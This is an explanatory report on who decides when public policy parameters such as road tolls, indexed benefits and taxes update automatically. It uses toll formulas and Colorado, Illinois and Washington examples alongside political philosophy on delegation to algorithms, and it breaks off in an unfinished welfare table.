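# The Human Role in Public Policy When Its Parameters Update Automatically

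## What is updated, and where people come into it

Many government policies depend on policy parameters, which are numbers or settings such as a tax rate, a benefit level, a road toll, or the income above which a family no longer qualifies for help. Most of the time a parameter changes because a legislature, a minister or a board decides to change it. In some policies, though, officials write an update rule once, and from then on that procedure turns new data into a new value for the parameter. An automatic update is a change to a policy parameter that takes effect without a new human decision.

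The Illinois Tollway board used both methods in a single vote in August 2026. Miller (2026) reports in *Illinois Tollway board approves toll increases beginning in 2027* that the board chose to raise the average car toll from 7 to 11 cents a mile in 2027. Every two years after that, tolls will rise with the consumer price index, by at most 8 percent each time, without anyone having to choose the increase. This link to prices is a fixed formula, an update rule that is written in advance and does not itself change. Indexation of pensions and benefits works the same way.

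A learning system is an update rule that changes in response to the results of its own earlier settings. An everyday example is a video site that changes how it ranks suggestions based on which earlier ones the viewer watched. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) gives a similar definition, in which a system learns insofar as new data alter its model and its internal decision-making logic. *TaxAgent* (2025) applies the idea to taxes, though only in a simulated economy. A language model sets tax rates, simulated households react, and the model receives the resulting productivity and equality figures before setting the next rates.

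In their contribution to *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken see learning systems as different in kind from older rule-based programs. People wrote each change to the rules in the older programs, whereas much of a learning system's updating happens inside the algorithm, where outsiders cannot follow it. Lodge and Mennicken add that no learning system starts out neutral, since somebody picked the initial settings and the data.

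### Decisions about people, advice, and changes to the policy itself

Public debate about government algorithms mostly concerns decisions about individuals. *Illustrations of Algorithmic Regulation* (2024) lists typical cases, including speed traps in Flemish towns and the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare allowance fraud. Such systems can do great harm, but they apply a policy to a person without changing the speed limit or the allowance that lawmakers set.

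Other systems only give advice, such as the software described in *Soul of a new machine*, an article on self-learning algorithms in public administration. The software calculates how a livestock disease could spread between farms. It then recommends quarantining one farm, quarantining a region or destroying the animals, but a person still has to give the order.

This report covers policies whose own parameters change automatically, as when a toll goes from $4 to $6 at five o'clock for everybody who enters the road, without any assessment of individual drivers. Mökander and Schroeder draw a related distinction between automating routine tasks and optimising policy, but their second category includes both informing a policy and adjusting it. That difference matters a good deal for the human role. An official who adopts a suggested rate has made a decision, while one who learns of the rate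 after drivers have started paying it has not. In practice the difference can be small, as when an official has adopted the last two hundred suggestions without reading them.

### The updating loop

A road toll makes a convenient running example because the arithmetic is short. Suppose a city wants traffic in a toll lane to move at a certain speed, and raises the toll when traffic is too slow:

new toll = old toll + step size × (target speed − observed speed)

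with the new toll never below a floor or above a cap. If the target is 50 km/h, traffic is moving at 42 km/h and the step size is $0.10 per km/h, the toll rises by 0.10 × 8 = $0.80. If traffic speeds up to 55 km/h, the toll falls by $0.50. The form is a general one. *ADAPT* (2026), which concerns the allocation of peer review in academic publishing, has the same structure: the next setting equals the present setting plus a step size multiplied by a signal from the data, within caps.

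Real toll lanes are more elaborate, but people make choices at the same five points.

1. **Goal.** Somebody decides what the toll is for. Under the Colorado Transportation Investment Office's *Tolling Policy* (2023), which governs express lanes that drivers pay to use, a road built with borrowed money may need tolls that maximise revenue, while a road that only has to cover its running costs can aim at moving more traffic.
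2. **Measurement.** Somebody decides what to record and what to leave out. In the office's yearly analysis, Benton (2026), in *FY 2026-27 Toll Rate Adjustment Technical Memo*, keeps ordinary crashes and bad weather in the speed data and removes major events with severe effects.
3. **Update rule.** Somebody picks the formula, the step size and the interval. Colorado's policy calls for a new calculation every five to fifteen minutes.
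4. **Application.** Somebody decides whether the new value takes effect by itself, within what range, and who may intervene. On the I-405 lanes near Seattle, the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 468-270-077* in its 2019 version let tolls "automatically adjust" between $0.75 and $10. If the pricing system failed, the transportation department could temporarily set tolls within the same range.
5. **Review.** Somebody decides how often to look at the results and who may alter the other four steps.

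Different bodies can make these choices. In Washington State, according to Oregon Tolling's *Toll Rate Setting and Adjustments*, the legislature decides which roads may have tolls, a commission sets the rates, and the transportation department runs the lanes.

### Values inside the formula

The toll formula looks like engineering, and once its terms are in place, it is. The terms themselves are another matter.

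Raising the target speed from 50 to 60 km/h increases the toll rise for the same traffic from $0.80 to $1.80. Drivers who pay get a faster lane, and more of the others end up in the free lanes alongside. US federal law requires such lanes to stay above 45 mph (72 km/h) 90 percent of the time, but operators can aim higher. The target on the TEXpress Lanes in Texas is 50 mph. The Riverside County Transportation Commission (RCTC) in California aims for 60 to 65 mph, according to its *15 Express Lanes Toll Schedule May 2020* (2020). Traffic data can show what drivers would pay under each target and who would be pushed out of the lane, but not which target is right.

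The choice of step size is only partly technical. Suppose that each extra dollar discourages enough drivers to raise the speed by 5 km/h. A step of $0.10 then closes half the gap at each update, so a shortfall of 8 km/h becomes 4, then 2. With a step of $0.50, the toll rises by $4 and the speed by 20 km/h, to 62. The next update cuts the toll by $6, and traffic slows to 32 km/h, worse than at the start. In general, the gap after each update is the old gap multiplied by (1 − step size × response), so the swings grow once the product of step size and response exceeds 2. A floor and a cap would contain them, but the toll would then bounce between the two. *ADAPT* describes a similar trade-off, in which small steps adjust the setting gradually and large ones drive it to its cap under sustained stress. Engineers can rule out the unstable values. Among the stable ones, a small step makes prices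 more predictable but congestion longer, and a large step does the reverse. Drivers on fixed shifts and the road's operator may well prefer different step sizes.

Toll caps show the conflict between keeping traffic moving and keeping tolls low. In December 2017 Virginia opened express lanes on I-66 without a cap, and on the second day the toll for solo drivers reached $40. Planetizen's *Dynamic Tolling Done Right* approves because the lanes kept moving, while the capped lanes near Seattle were missing the federal speed standard and risked closure as toll lanes. That judgment follows if the goal is speed, but someone who thinks a public road should not cost $40 in the morning would conclude from the same evidence that Virginia's lanes failed.

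Colorado faced a milder version in 2026. On the westbound lanes of I-70 Central, Benton found speeds below 45 mph 8.46 percent of the time at 5 p.m., close to the 10 percent that federal law allows, and recommended raising the toll cap from $6 to $7. The proposal covers both directions, although eastbound speeds fell below 45 mph at most 1.15 percent of the time in any hour he lists. The same memo shows the limit on how far the toll may move at once rising from $4.00 to $5.35, although the accompanying text recommends no change to it. Colorado's written policy sets that limit at 25 cents, but the board can authorise exceptions for particular projects, so the higher figures are not necessarily a breach. The proposed $5.35 equals the difference between the proposed floor of $1.65 and the proposed cap of $7.00, so the limit would no longer restrict toll changes within that range.

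The least obvious choice is to measure speed. A speed sensor gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one person in it. It does not detect the queue in the free lanes, or the people who have stopped making the trip because of the price. A city that measured the number of people carried per hour could set quite different tolls with an otherwise identical formula.

### In the loop, on the loop, or at the design stage

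People can have three roles in a loop like this. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each update before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, updates take effect automatically while a person watches and can stop them. An override is a decision to cancel, suspend or replace an update. In the third role, people choose the goal, the rule and the limits at the design stage, then leave the loop alone until the next review.

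Huang, Gil-Garcia and Gascó-Hernández (2024), in *Exploring the Complexity of AI Applications in the Public Sector*, consider a system more autonomous the less people control it while it operates. They rate predictive policing software as low in autonomy because officers usually examine and approve its results. They rate the US Department of Education's student-aid chatbot as high because staff do not review most of its answers before users see them.

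How often a parameter changes limits where people can be involved. An official can approve a yearly pension increase, but the toll on I-70 Central, which is open around the clock, is recalculated every five to fifteen minutes, or 96 to 288 times a day. A person approving each result could do little except agree. In Colorado, people therefore work mainly at design and review. The Colorado Transportation Investment Office's *Tolling Policy and FY2026-27 Recommended Toll Rate Adjustments* (2026) lets the office's board approve the initial pricing criteria and their annual adjustment, and direct staff to consider changes that reflect its priorities.

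The board made use of this in May 2026. Staff had proposed a general increase of 4.5 percent, in line with consumer prices for transportation, and directors asked them to reconsider relying on that index. *Approval of Fiscal Year 2026-27 Revised Toll Rate Adjustment* (Brown and Benton, 2026) instead proposes 3.6 percent, the rise in the lanes' own operating and maintenance costs. It also proposes a toll index specific to the office to replace consumer prices in future years. So people at the review step questioned the measure as well as the result. The effect on drivers was smaller than the percentages suggest, because staff round every toll up to the next five cents. The basic transponder toll on one stretch of I-25 goes from $1.50 to $1.60 under either proposal, and the northbound evening peak toll is five cents lower under the revised one.

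### Yeung's classification

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, proposed a widely used classification of algorithmic regulation in 2017. In her account, any system of regulation has to set a standard, gather information and intervene when behaviour departs from the standard. Algorithms can do each job in two ways, which gives eight combinations. The standard may be fixed or adaptive, the information may describe the past or predict the future, and the intervention may follow automatically or go to a human as a recommendation. A speed camera combines a fixed limit with a record of what the driver has just done. The congestion toll has an adaptive standard, measured speeds and automatic charging. If the operator replaced measured speeds with a forecast for the next quarter of an hour, the system would become predictive, with the other two features unchanged.

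Automatic updating falls in the adaptive half of Yeung's taxonomy, but it doesn't fit there neatly. Yeung's distinction between automatic and advisory intervention concerns what happens to the regulated person, and a parameter can update automatically even where a human handles every case. For example, software might lower the risk score at which a restaurant goes on an inspection list but leave the inspector to decide whether to visit. "Adaptive" is also too broad here, since it could describe both a toll that follows consumer prices and a toll whose formula changes automatically.

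Later researchers have found other gaps. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) discusses work by Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede on security systems that flag travellers for extra checks. A flag is more than a recommendation but less than an automatic penalty. Bellanova and de Goede also object that security agencies often do not specify their goal in advance. If that is true elsewhere, the updating loop may run without its first step, specifying a goal.

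### What "keeping the human role" could mean

Demands to keep humans in control of such systems can mean at least four different things, and an arrangement may provide one without the others.

One way people can be involved is by causing the outcome. When a driver on I-70 pays a $6 toll at 5 p.m., no official chose that price for that moment, but a board had decided it could not be $7. Whether people caused the $6 toll depends on how far back one traces its causes.

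People can also have the power to change the outcome. This power can go unused for years, but it has to be quick enough to matter. A board that reviews prices once a year can correct next year's tolls but not this evening's.

Understanding a result is also separate from having the power to change it. Anyone with the old toll, the speed and the formula can check the $0.80 by hand. *Soul of a new machine* holds that operators of learning systems cannot trace how the machine reached a given output and can judge the machine only by how well it predicts. An operator could still switch such a system off without being able to explain its results.

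The last is answering for the outcome, which means giving reasons to the people affected and bearing the consequences if those reasons are poor. A minister may have to answer for an indexed benefit that she did not set and cannot change without parliament, while the analyst who best understands the index answers to nobody outside the office. Colorado's directors could change the tolls and had just secured a lower increase. Yet the Colorado Transportation Investment Office's *Board of Directors Minutes* (2026) for 17 June, when the revised tolls came up for approval, record no public comment and no vote on the tolls, although they do record a vote approving the previous meeting's minutes. Directors thanked the staff for reducing the increase.

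## The argument that automation removes the stage at which values are weighed

Critics of automatic updating worry about losing the value-weighing stage, the point in making a policy at which people openly compare and rank competing values, such as quick journeys and low tolls. For example, Colorado's toll directors questioned the use of consumer prices in May 2026 because staff had brought them a proposed increase. The Illinois Tollway's increases after 2027 will need no proposal. Its board can reopen the matter at any time, but if no member does, tolls will rise without anyone having to explain why they should follow consumer prices.

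Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Governments make policy in stages. They define a problem, design and choose a response, carry it out and evaluate the results.
2. Between evaluating the results and defining the problem again there is an interval, in which people argue about which results count as failures and what the next version of the policy should achieve.
3. An automatic update goes straight from a measured result to a new setting, which closes the interval.
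4. No other part of the process does the same work as the interval.
5. So where parameters update automatically, the contest over values loses its place.

Much of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. The third premise is clearest in the toll formula. Subtracting the observed speed from the target is already an evaluation, and it assumes that slow traffic in the toll lane is the problem. People looking at the same two numbers might have concluded that the target was too high or that the city needed more buses.

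### Evaluation without a pause

The most detailed evidence for the argument comes from *Data-Driven Policy Making and Its Impacts on Regulation* (Valli Buttow, 2024). To learn how heavy use of data would change the way governments make rules, Valli Buttow, of the University of Lausanne, studied the advice of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose papers guide national governments. She collected 68 OECD working and policy papers, published between January 2019 and September 2023, that linked policy, public services and new technology, and chose 22 of them for close analysis.

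She coded these documents in two ways. One set of codes recorded which of five stages a proposal belonged to: defining, designing, deciding, implementing or evaluating. The other set marked passages relevant to problems such as hidden political choices, or predictions that close off alternatives. These codes came from critical data studies, a field that examines how people collect and interpret data and the political effects of doing so.

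The OECD papers described uses for data at every stage. Governments could define problems by combining existing records, and could forecast new problems. At the design stage, machine learning could predict which people were likely to comply with a measure. Software could summarise public consultations and social media posts for decision-makers. During implementation, officials could collect data continuously and vary a policy by place or time. Evaluation could become, in the words of one OECD paper, "an open, ongoing process rather than an internal, snapshot moment."

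Valli Buttow's main finding is that these proposals merge separate stages in two places. Design merges with implementation because the OECD encourages governments to build and test the delivery tool while they are still working out the policy. A measure may then be in force on a small scale before anyone has formally decided to adopt it, and it needs a temporary legal basis. She warns that if such experiments became common, people could find it harder to know what the law is.

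The other merger, between evaluating and defining, is the one that matters for automatic updating. The OECD presents continuous evaluation as a gain because a government could notice harm early and respond. Valli Buttow replies that if governments eliminate or automate the time between the two stages, the space for public debate could shrink severely. She expects this to shift power from lawmakers to agencies and technical teams. A policy that has to adapt quickly needs open-ended legislation, so lawmakers would set general principles, which the agencies and teams would turn into concrete measures and keep changing. She foresees classic democratic institutions declining, although citizens' councils or online platforms might take over some of the scrutiny. She also expects people to comply less, since in her view they accept rules partly because of the public debate that went into them.

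The OECD also has a reservation, but for a different reason. One of its papers notes that real-time data would allow frequent adjustment to market conditions, but that constant reformulation "may undermine stable, long term policy signals." A firm deciding whether to build a cleaner factory wants to know roughly what the emission cap will be in ten years, and may wait if the cap changes every month. Valli Buttow remarks that the papers raise such cautions but play them down relative to the expected benefits.

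Her study is evidence of what an influential organisation recommends. She points out that the papers contain few working examples and that what governments do with the advice is a separate question. Many of the proposals also fall well short of automatic updating. A ministry that receives live unemployment figures still has to decide how to respond, and might debate its policy more often than one that waits three years for an evaluation. The interval disappears only when a new figure changes the parameter automatically.

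The forecast about legislatures is harder to assess. Washington State fits it, because a commission sets tolls there. But legislatures were delegating policy details to agencies long before anyone proposed real-time policymaking, so an arrangement like Washington's cannot show that data caused the shift.

### Fewer debates, or no way to find the values

The argument has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that automatic updating leaves fewer occasions for debate. A legislature that votes on a benefit every year has a regular opportunity to ask what the benefit is for, but once it indexes the benefit, it must create that opportunity itself. This loss is a matter of degree, and regular reviews could make up for much of it.

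In the strong version of the argument, people find out what they value only by choosing between concrete policies. If that is right, they cannot fully weigh their values in a debate held beforehand, however thorough it is.

The classic source for this idea in the study of government is Lindblom (1959), *The science of "muddling" through*. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, imagined an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. By the textbook method, she would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each was worth how much of every other. She would then survey all possible policies and pick the one with the highest total value. Lindblom thought this would require a "prodigious" inquiry. He proposed that she instead take one fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level,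 and qualify it with one or two others, without trying to rank the rest. A table from the article, reproduced in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, shows that the textbook method clarifies values before the analysis of policies begins, whereas in Lindblom's method the two are "closely intertwined".

A toll board would have the same difficulty. Asked whether they care about fast traffic or affordable tolls, its members will say both. Now suppose they must choose between a $6 cap, under which the lane runs too slowly 8 percent of the time, and a $7 cap, under which it does so 5 percent of the time. A director who picks the $6 cap has learned that three percentage points of reliability are not worth a dollar to her. A system that sets the cap automatically needs that judgment in advance, as part of its objective function, the mathematical statement of what it is to maximise or minimise.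 A simple objective function would tell it to minimise

cap in dollars + w × percentage of time the lane is too slow

where w is the number of dollars it is worth charging to remove one percentage point of slow running. The $7 cap comes out better if 7 + 5w is less than 6 + 8w, which means a w above about $0.33. With that w, the formula also favours raising a $15 cap to $16 for the same improvement, and a director who accepted the first increase might well refuse the second. A more elaborate formula could allow for this, but somebody would have to know her answer at $15 before she had faced the choice.

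The American philosopher John Dewey had earlier made a general case for the same view. He treated an end as a working proposal that people revise as they learn what it takes to reach it. One of his illustrations was Charles Lamb's comic tale of people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then keep burning down houses to get more. Roast pork is worth having, but whether it is worth burning down a house for is a judgment that has to take the means into account. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* places Lindblom in this tradition because he held that people cannot and should not define purposes in the abstract. It adds that people who disagree about the purpose of a policy can often agree on the policy itself. Two directors can vote for the $7 cap, one for the sake of bus passengers and the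 other for the sake of bondholders, but an objective function would force them to agree on the cap's purpose, which they don't need to do to vote for it.

Critics of automatic updating cannot easily rely on Lindblom, though, because he favoured continuous small adjustments by trial and error, and a toll formula with a small step size makes adjustments of that kind. But an administrator comparing two policies may notice that she cares about something she had overlooked. The formula only subtracts one speed from another, and later updates are no more likely than the first to reveal that the target was wrong.

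The strong version would count against any law that settles a matter in advance, including an ordinary speed limit. It is more plausible if limited to unfamiliar results. People who have lived with tolls between $4 and $7 know roughly what they are trading, and lose little if a formula moves the toll within that range. But a board asked a year earlier about a price like the $40 toll on I-66 in Virginia could only have guessed at its own reaction.

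Error rates raise the same difficulty. Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* gives the example of a British algorithm that picks out housing benefit claims for review. Official figures showed that two-thirds of the claims it rated as high-risk were legitimate. The algorithm selects individual cases, but its threshold for review could easily update automatically. Until the ratio is known, it is hard to decide, or even to think of asking, whether it is acceptable to investigate two legitimate claims for every doubtful one.

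### Policies that never had stages

Real policymaking seldom follows the separate stages described in the first premise. Valli Buttow uses the five stages as a framework for analysis and accepts that in practice they overlap, run backwards or are skipped. Lindblom's article attacks the orderly model. Relying on him for the strong version of the argument therefore creates a problem for the premises as they stand, because if values and analysis were always intertwined, there was no separate stage for automation to remove.

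However, the argument does not depend on policymaking having distinct stages. It requires only that somebody has to choose again at some point in the process. Lindblom's administrators weigh values as they choose, so when a formula makes further choices unnecessary, they stop weighing values too. The loss may even be greater on his account than on the one with stages, where a separate debate about values could continue after the choices had ended.

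But critics have to give up the idea that people weigh values in a single place. People can argue about tolls in a legislature, a newspaper, a courtroom or an election campaign, and automatic updating leaves all of these open. Governments also deal with conflicts between values without ranking them. A city might favour fast traffic for some years and then, after enough complaints, keep tolls low for the next few. A fixed target stops this alternation until somebody changes the target.

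### Settling the values at the design stage

The design-stage objection contradicts the fourth premise. Choosing the target speed, the cap and the step size already involves values, so the weighing may simply happen earlier, and it may even improve. A person writing a formula has to state what a faster journey is worth, which an official with a vague duty to keep tolls "reasonable" never has to do. Boston Review (2024) attributes a similar view to Josh Simons, who holds that designing an algorithm forces institutions to make intentional choices. He thinks this can make collective decisions more openly political, and so help political equality.

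Hatipoğlu agrees that political judgment has to come before optimisation, but doubts that it stays visible afterwards. Once officials have turned a value judgment into a model, citizens see a score or a ranking that looks like a technical result. Even if the design-stage debate was open and thorough, ten years later drivers who were too young to take part in it will know only that "the system" sets the toll.

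*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) presents a much more ambitious version of the design-stage idea. Technocracy means rule by technical experts, and Sætra considers a government in which AI systems replace the experts. The defence has three premises. The first is that politics must begin by finding a society's fundamental moral values, and that people should judge policies by them. The second is that governments should implement the policies that are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including complex economic questions. The conclusion is that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. The third premise was an assumption about the future, and Sætra wrote that AI could not yet support a full technocracy.

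To keep the technical doubts apart from the political ones, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies that beat those of human experts. No one can work out how. He then considers five reasons for refusing to use it:

- **People need politics in order to flourish.** Sætra replies that most citizens already take little part in making policy, and that more of them might join a debate confined to fundamental values.
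- **A government without participation lacks legitimacy.** Here he points to WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became more efficient, and participants thought the results fairer.
- **Computers should not decide matters that affect people's wellbeing.** Taken literally, this would rule out brake assistance in cars.
- **Nobody can follow the reasoning.** Politicians rely on economists whose methods they do not understand, and can judge a tax system by its results.
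- **Nobody is accountable.** A government could hold the system's producers responsible, or set up a council to oversee it.

Sætra does not think these replies are enough without safeguards. He argues that people must keep control of society's basic goals, that a body must supervise the systems, and that there must be a way to intervene when they fail. His example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when models trained on normal behaviour had problems because people's behaviour changed.

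With such safeguards, Sætra has a good answer to the weak version of the value-weighing argument, because people would still debate values regularly, perhaps more than they do now. The strong version is a bigger problem for him, because his first premise assumes that a society can settle its values and then hand over the choice of policies. A council asked to rank speed and affordability in general would be in no better position than the toll director was before she saw the two caps. Sætra could let the council examine the consequences of particular policies and revise its goals accordingly, but it would then be choosing between policies again, and less of the technocracy would remain.

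In later remarks, Sætra sounds more worried about what such a system would leave out. On the podcast Pondering AI, he criticises the wish to "optimize away" the social and political side of problems. A University of Oslo announcement for one of his lectures says that if human involvement in politics matters, it may need new and stronger defences.

The legal philosopher John Danaher had already raised the opposite concern in *The Threat of Algocracy*, which defines "algocracy" as a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if each system produces good results and people had sound reasons for adopting it.

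Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Older warehouses kept books with books and furniture with furniture, so workers could find things by understanding the arrangement. Amazon's software assigns each item to any free space, which wastes less room, but workers cannot find anything without the software's directions. They know only what the system is for. Danaher thinks citizens need more than this from a government that can coerce them. Even if they know that an algorithm accurately picks out likely tax evaders, they must also be able to examine and criticise the factors it relies on, though not every line of code.

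Danaher doubts that having people review the algorithms would solve the problem. Some systems are too complex for anyone to explain, and most citizens and judges would need specialists to explain the rest. Review would then replace rule by algorithm with rule by a small group of people who understood algorithms. Sætra points out that governments already depend on experts, but Danaher regards that dependence as a compromise that people should reduce if they can. He does not propose getting rid of the systems, however, since they can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He is pessimistic about the resulting trade-off.

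The two disagree about whether people can control a system if they see only its results. Suppose an opaque pricing system meets its speed target mainly by driving away commuters from one poor suburb. The board's reports show fast traffic and healthy revenue. Judging by results works only if somebody thought to record who had stopped using the road. If the board could see that the system relied heavily on where drivers lived, it would have another way to notice the problem. Danaher's argument is more convincing in a case like this. His concern is much weaker for a fixed formula that any driver can check by hand.

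### Freedom from other people's discretion

The value-weighing argument also assumes that something is lost when officials stop deciding. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that citizens may gain freedom and equality instead. They draw on neo-republicanism, a school of political philosophy associated with Philip Pettit, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will. The usual example is a slave whose master is kind. The master may never interfere, but the slave still depends on his goodwill.

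Officials with discretion have a little of that power. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" can decide whom to stop, and courts often defer to the officer's judgment. Sparks and Jayaram point out that an automated system has no will and does not care whether anyone showed it respect. It also applies the same rule to everybody, so people can know what to expect and plan their lives. They make a similar argument from equality, using the philosopher Niko Kolodny's point that inherited laws avoid one kind of hierarchy because the people who wrote them are dead, and nobody has to live as a dead person's inferior.

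Their argument concerns the administration of law, such as decisions about who gets a fine, a loan or a prison sentence. Some of it also applies to policy parameters. A minister who sets a fuel tax by hand can freeze it before an election, and one who sets tolls road by road can favour the districts that vote for her. A fixed formula removes those opportunities. But a toll applies to every driver on the road, so an official who sets it has less power over any one person than a police officer does.

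The argument also applies better to fixed formulas than to learning systems. A pensioner can work out roughly what indexation will do for her, but she has no such assurance with a system that revises its own rule. Sparks and Jayaram accept that automation could simply pass on the will of whoever designed it. To prevent this, they say the people's representatives or their delegates must adopt the system, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must rely only on considerations that everybody can accept. A bank's lending algorithm would fail these tests. Their conditions leave a large place for public argument about values, but they reject letting officials reopen that argument in each case.

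Sparks and Jayaram have a reservation about even that much automation. People can blame an official and expect her to feel it, which gives them a modest influence over those who govern them. They can complain about an automated system, but resenting it is pointless. They can blame its designers, but the further the designers are from a decision, the more easily they can say they did not foresee it. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters. It probably matters more for a prison sentence than for a toll, though someone who lost her job because she could no longer afford the drive might disagree.

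### Parameters that change because nobody acts

All these arguments compare automatic updating with a process in which people decide, but often the alternative is that nobody does anything. Congress raised the US federal minimum wage to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and left it there for the next fifteen years, while inflation cut its purchasing power by nearly a third without any member having to vote for a reduction. In the same way, the federal petrol tax reached 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993, stayed at that rate for the next thirty years, and lost more than half its value.

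The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this policy drift. A policy's effects change because the world around it changes while the text stays the same, often because opponents of an update are able to block it. Under inflation, an amount fixed in dollars has an update rule of its own:

real value next year = real value this year ÷ (1 + inflation rate)

At 3 percent inflation, a frozen benefit loses about 26 percent of its real value in ten years. A legislature that declines to index a benefit is therefore still letting its value change automatically rather than by human decision, and no one designed that change or gave it a target or a floor.

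This makes the weak version of the argument considerably less convincing. Measuring how much debate indexation displaces requires counting the debates that happen without it, and there may be few. Even a scheduled decision does not guarantee much debate, as the Colorado board's June 2026 meeting suggests.

Drift differs from indexation in one way that helps the critics, because a frozen minimum wage gives low-paid workers a stronger reason to complain every year, and their complaints can force an open debate. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted to raise the wage to $15 in stages, after the kind of debate about poverty, jobs and small businesses that critics of automation want to protect. The Senate did not take up the bill, and the wage stayed where it was. Indexation from 2009 would have preserved workers' purchasing power, but it would also have removed much of the pressure for that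 vote.

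## Writing the goal in advance

If people can settle values at the design stage, they might keep control because they choose the goal, writing the objective function and leaving a machine to find the settings that score best on it. That argument is harder to defend for learning systems than for indexation, because nobody knows beforehand which settings a learning system will produce.

Mökander and Schroeder explore the harder case in a thought experiment about taxes. They imagine a country where people broadly agree that the state should reduce economic inequality and disagree only about how. They admit that such agreement is very unlikely, but the assumption is useful because it rules out a dispute over the goal as the cause of any remaining problems.

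The government of this country hands tax policy to a system that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions, receives a score and learns which actions raise it. The system varies taxes across the population, observes in real time how people respond, and revises the taxes to reduce inequality further. It both tries new taxes and repeats those that have worked. Because the economy keeps changing, it never settles on a final tax code. Researchers had already built a similar system, the AI Economist, but only to inform policy through simulations, whereas this system would apply its results directly to taxpayers.

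Before it starts, policymakers have to choose a goal, the levers the system may pull and the data it may see.

The goal would probably combine several measures of inequality in income and wealth. One is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. Without further constraints, a system could meet such a goal by making everyone poorer. If half the population earns 20 and the other half 100, the Gini coefficient is 0.33, and cutting everyone to 10 would lower it to 0. Mökander and Schroeder therefore want a constraint against levelling down, such as the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off people in society as well off as possible. They also note that governments have better records of how much money people have than of what they do with it or how it affects their wellbeing, so a goal that a system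 can measure is likely to be about money.

The levers are the parts of the tax code the system can change, namely what the state taxes, at what rates, and with which exemptions and credits. Reinforcement learning optimizes only for its goal, within its constraints, so the fewer levers the system has, the less unintended harm it can do.

The system would need linked records of income, wealth, attitudes and behaviour, not just national averages, because it learns by comparing how particular people and groups react to different taxes. Even Sweden, where most people can file a tax return with a tap on their phone, lacks the infrastructure for this.

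### A system that works as intended

Critics of government algorithms usually focus on failures such as discrimination and leaks of private data. Mökander and Schroeder ask what would be wrong with a tax system without these failures, and find three tensions.

Pursuing equality sacrifices other values, such as individual freedom. A parliament that wants more equality can stop when it sees what the next step would do to people's freedom, but an automatic system stops only at a constraint that someone has already written.

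The system also overrides people's sense of what they owe each other. Many people see their taxes as a contribution to society, but the system treats taxpayers as sources of revenue and subjects in an experiment. Mökander and Schroeder rely here on Kant's idea that people should not treat each other merely as means.

Finally, the arrangement conflicts with people's view that they determine their own lives, especially if the system learns to shape what they want.

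The second objection is somewhat too broad. Finance ministries already forecast how taxpayers will react and set rates accordingly, and Mökander and Schroeder themselves describe the system as intensifying an old trend and note that taxation is only one part of life. The continuous experiment is a bigger change. Two neighbours with the same income might pay different taxes so that the system can learn from the comparison. This would be hard to justify to the one who pays more, even if the results later reduced inequality.

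### Weber's two kinds of rationality

The old trend is what the German sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a drive towards a world in which people can, in principle, master everything by calculation. In taxation, for example, medieval towns and villages owed collective quotas, set by tradition or rules of thumb and administered by local nobles, whereas modern states apply explicit, calculable rules to the whole population.

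Weber distinguished two ways of acting rationally. Instrumental rationality, as Mökander and Schroeder use the term, means finding the most calculable and efficient way to reach a given objective. Value rationality is the idea that some human choices should be exempt from such calculation. Weber himself defined it as doing something because one believes it is right in itself, regardless of the outcome.

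Two plumbers might both declare cash income that the tax office would never have found, one because she thinks she owes honesty to her fellow citizens (value rationality) and the other because of an overestimate of the chance of a fine (instrumental rationality). The tax system records the same payment from both. If fines raised slightly more money than appeals to civic duty, a system whose only goal is revenue would switch to fines, and the first plumber might then lose her reason for paying.

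Mökander and Schroeder agree with Weber that science can supply means but cannot dictate ends, which seems to support leaving ends to people and means to machines. But instrumental action in Weber's full sense also includes weighing the end against its side effects and against other ends the person might pursue. A machine with a fixed goal only searches for means after this weighing is over, and many side effects come to light only later.

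Weber feared that rationalisation would trap people in an "iron cage" of rules. Mökander and Schroeder are less pessimistic, since a well-run bureaucracy can also leave people freer in their private lives. But they doubt that making the system fair, transparent and accountable would remove the three tensions. Such measures rest on the same belief that society is calculable, and they would make the system better at pursuing its goal but would not allow for other goals. Inconsistent enforcement has also shielded people from the full effect of their laws, and if the state applied every rule exactly, they might realise that they had never much liked the rules.

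Mökander and Schroeder think the main benefit of automated policy is that somebody has to state its goals openly and formally, so that others can dispute them. Most citizens could argue about whether equality means equal incomes or equal opportunities, even though few could follow the learning algorithm.

### One number between two policies

An objective function has to be much more precise than a statement in favour of equality. Suppose a country has two groups of the same size. Under policy A, people in one group have an income of 20 and people in the other have 100. Under policy B, the incomes are 30 and 80. Parties could fight an election over whether to choose A, which produces more total income, or B, which gives the poorer group more.

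Economists often compare such policies with a welfare function:

welfare = sum over both groups of c^(1−ρ) ÷ (1−ρ)

Here c is a group's income, and ρ (rho) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. When ρ is 0, the formula adds up the incomes. When ρ is 1, it would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm of c instead.

| ρ | Welfare under A (20 and 100) | Welfare under B (30 and 80) | Higher |
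|---|---|---|---|
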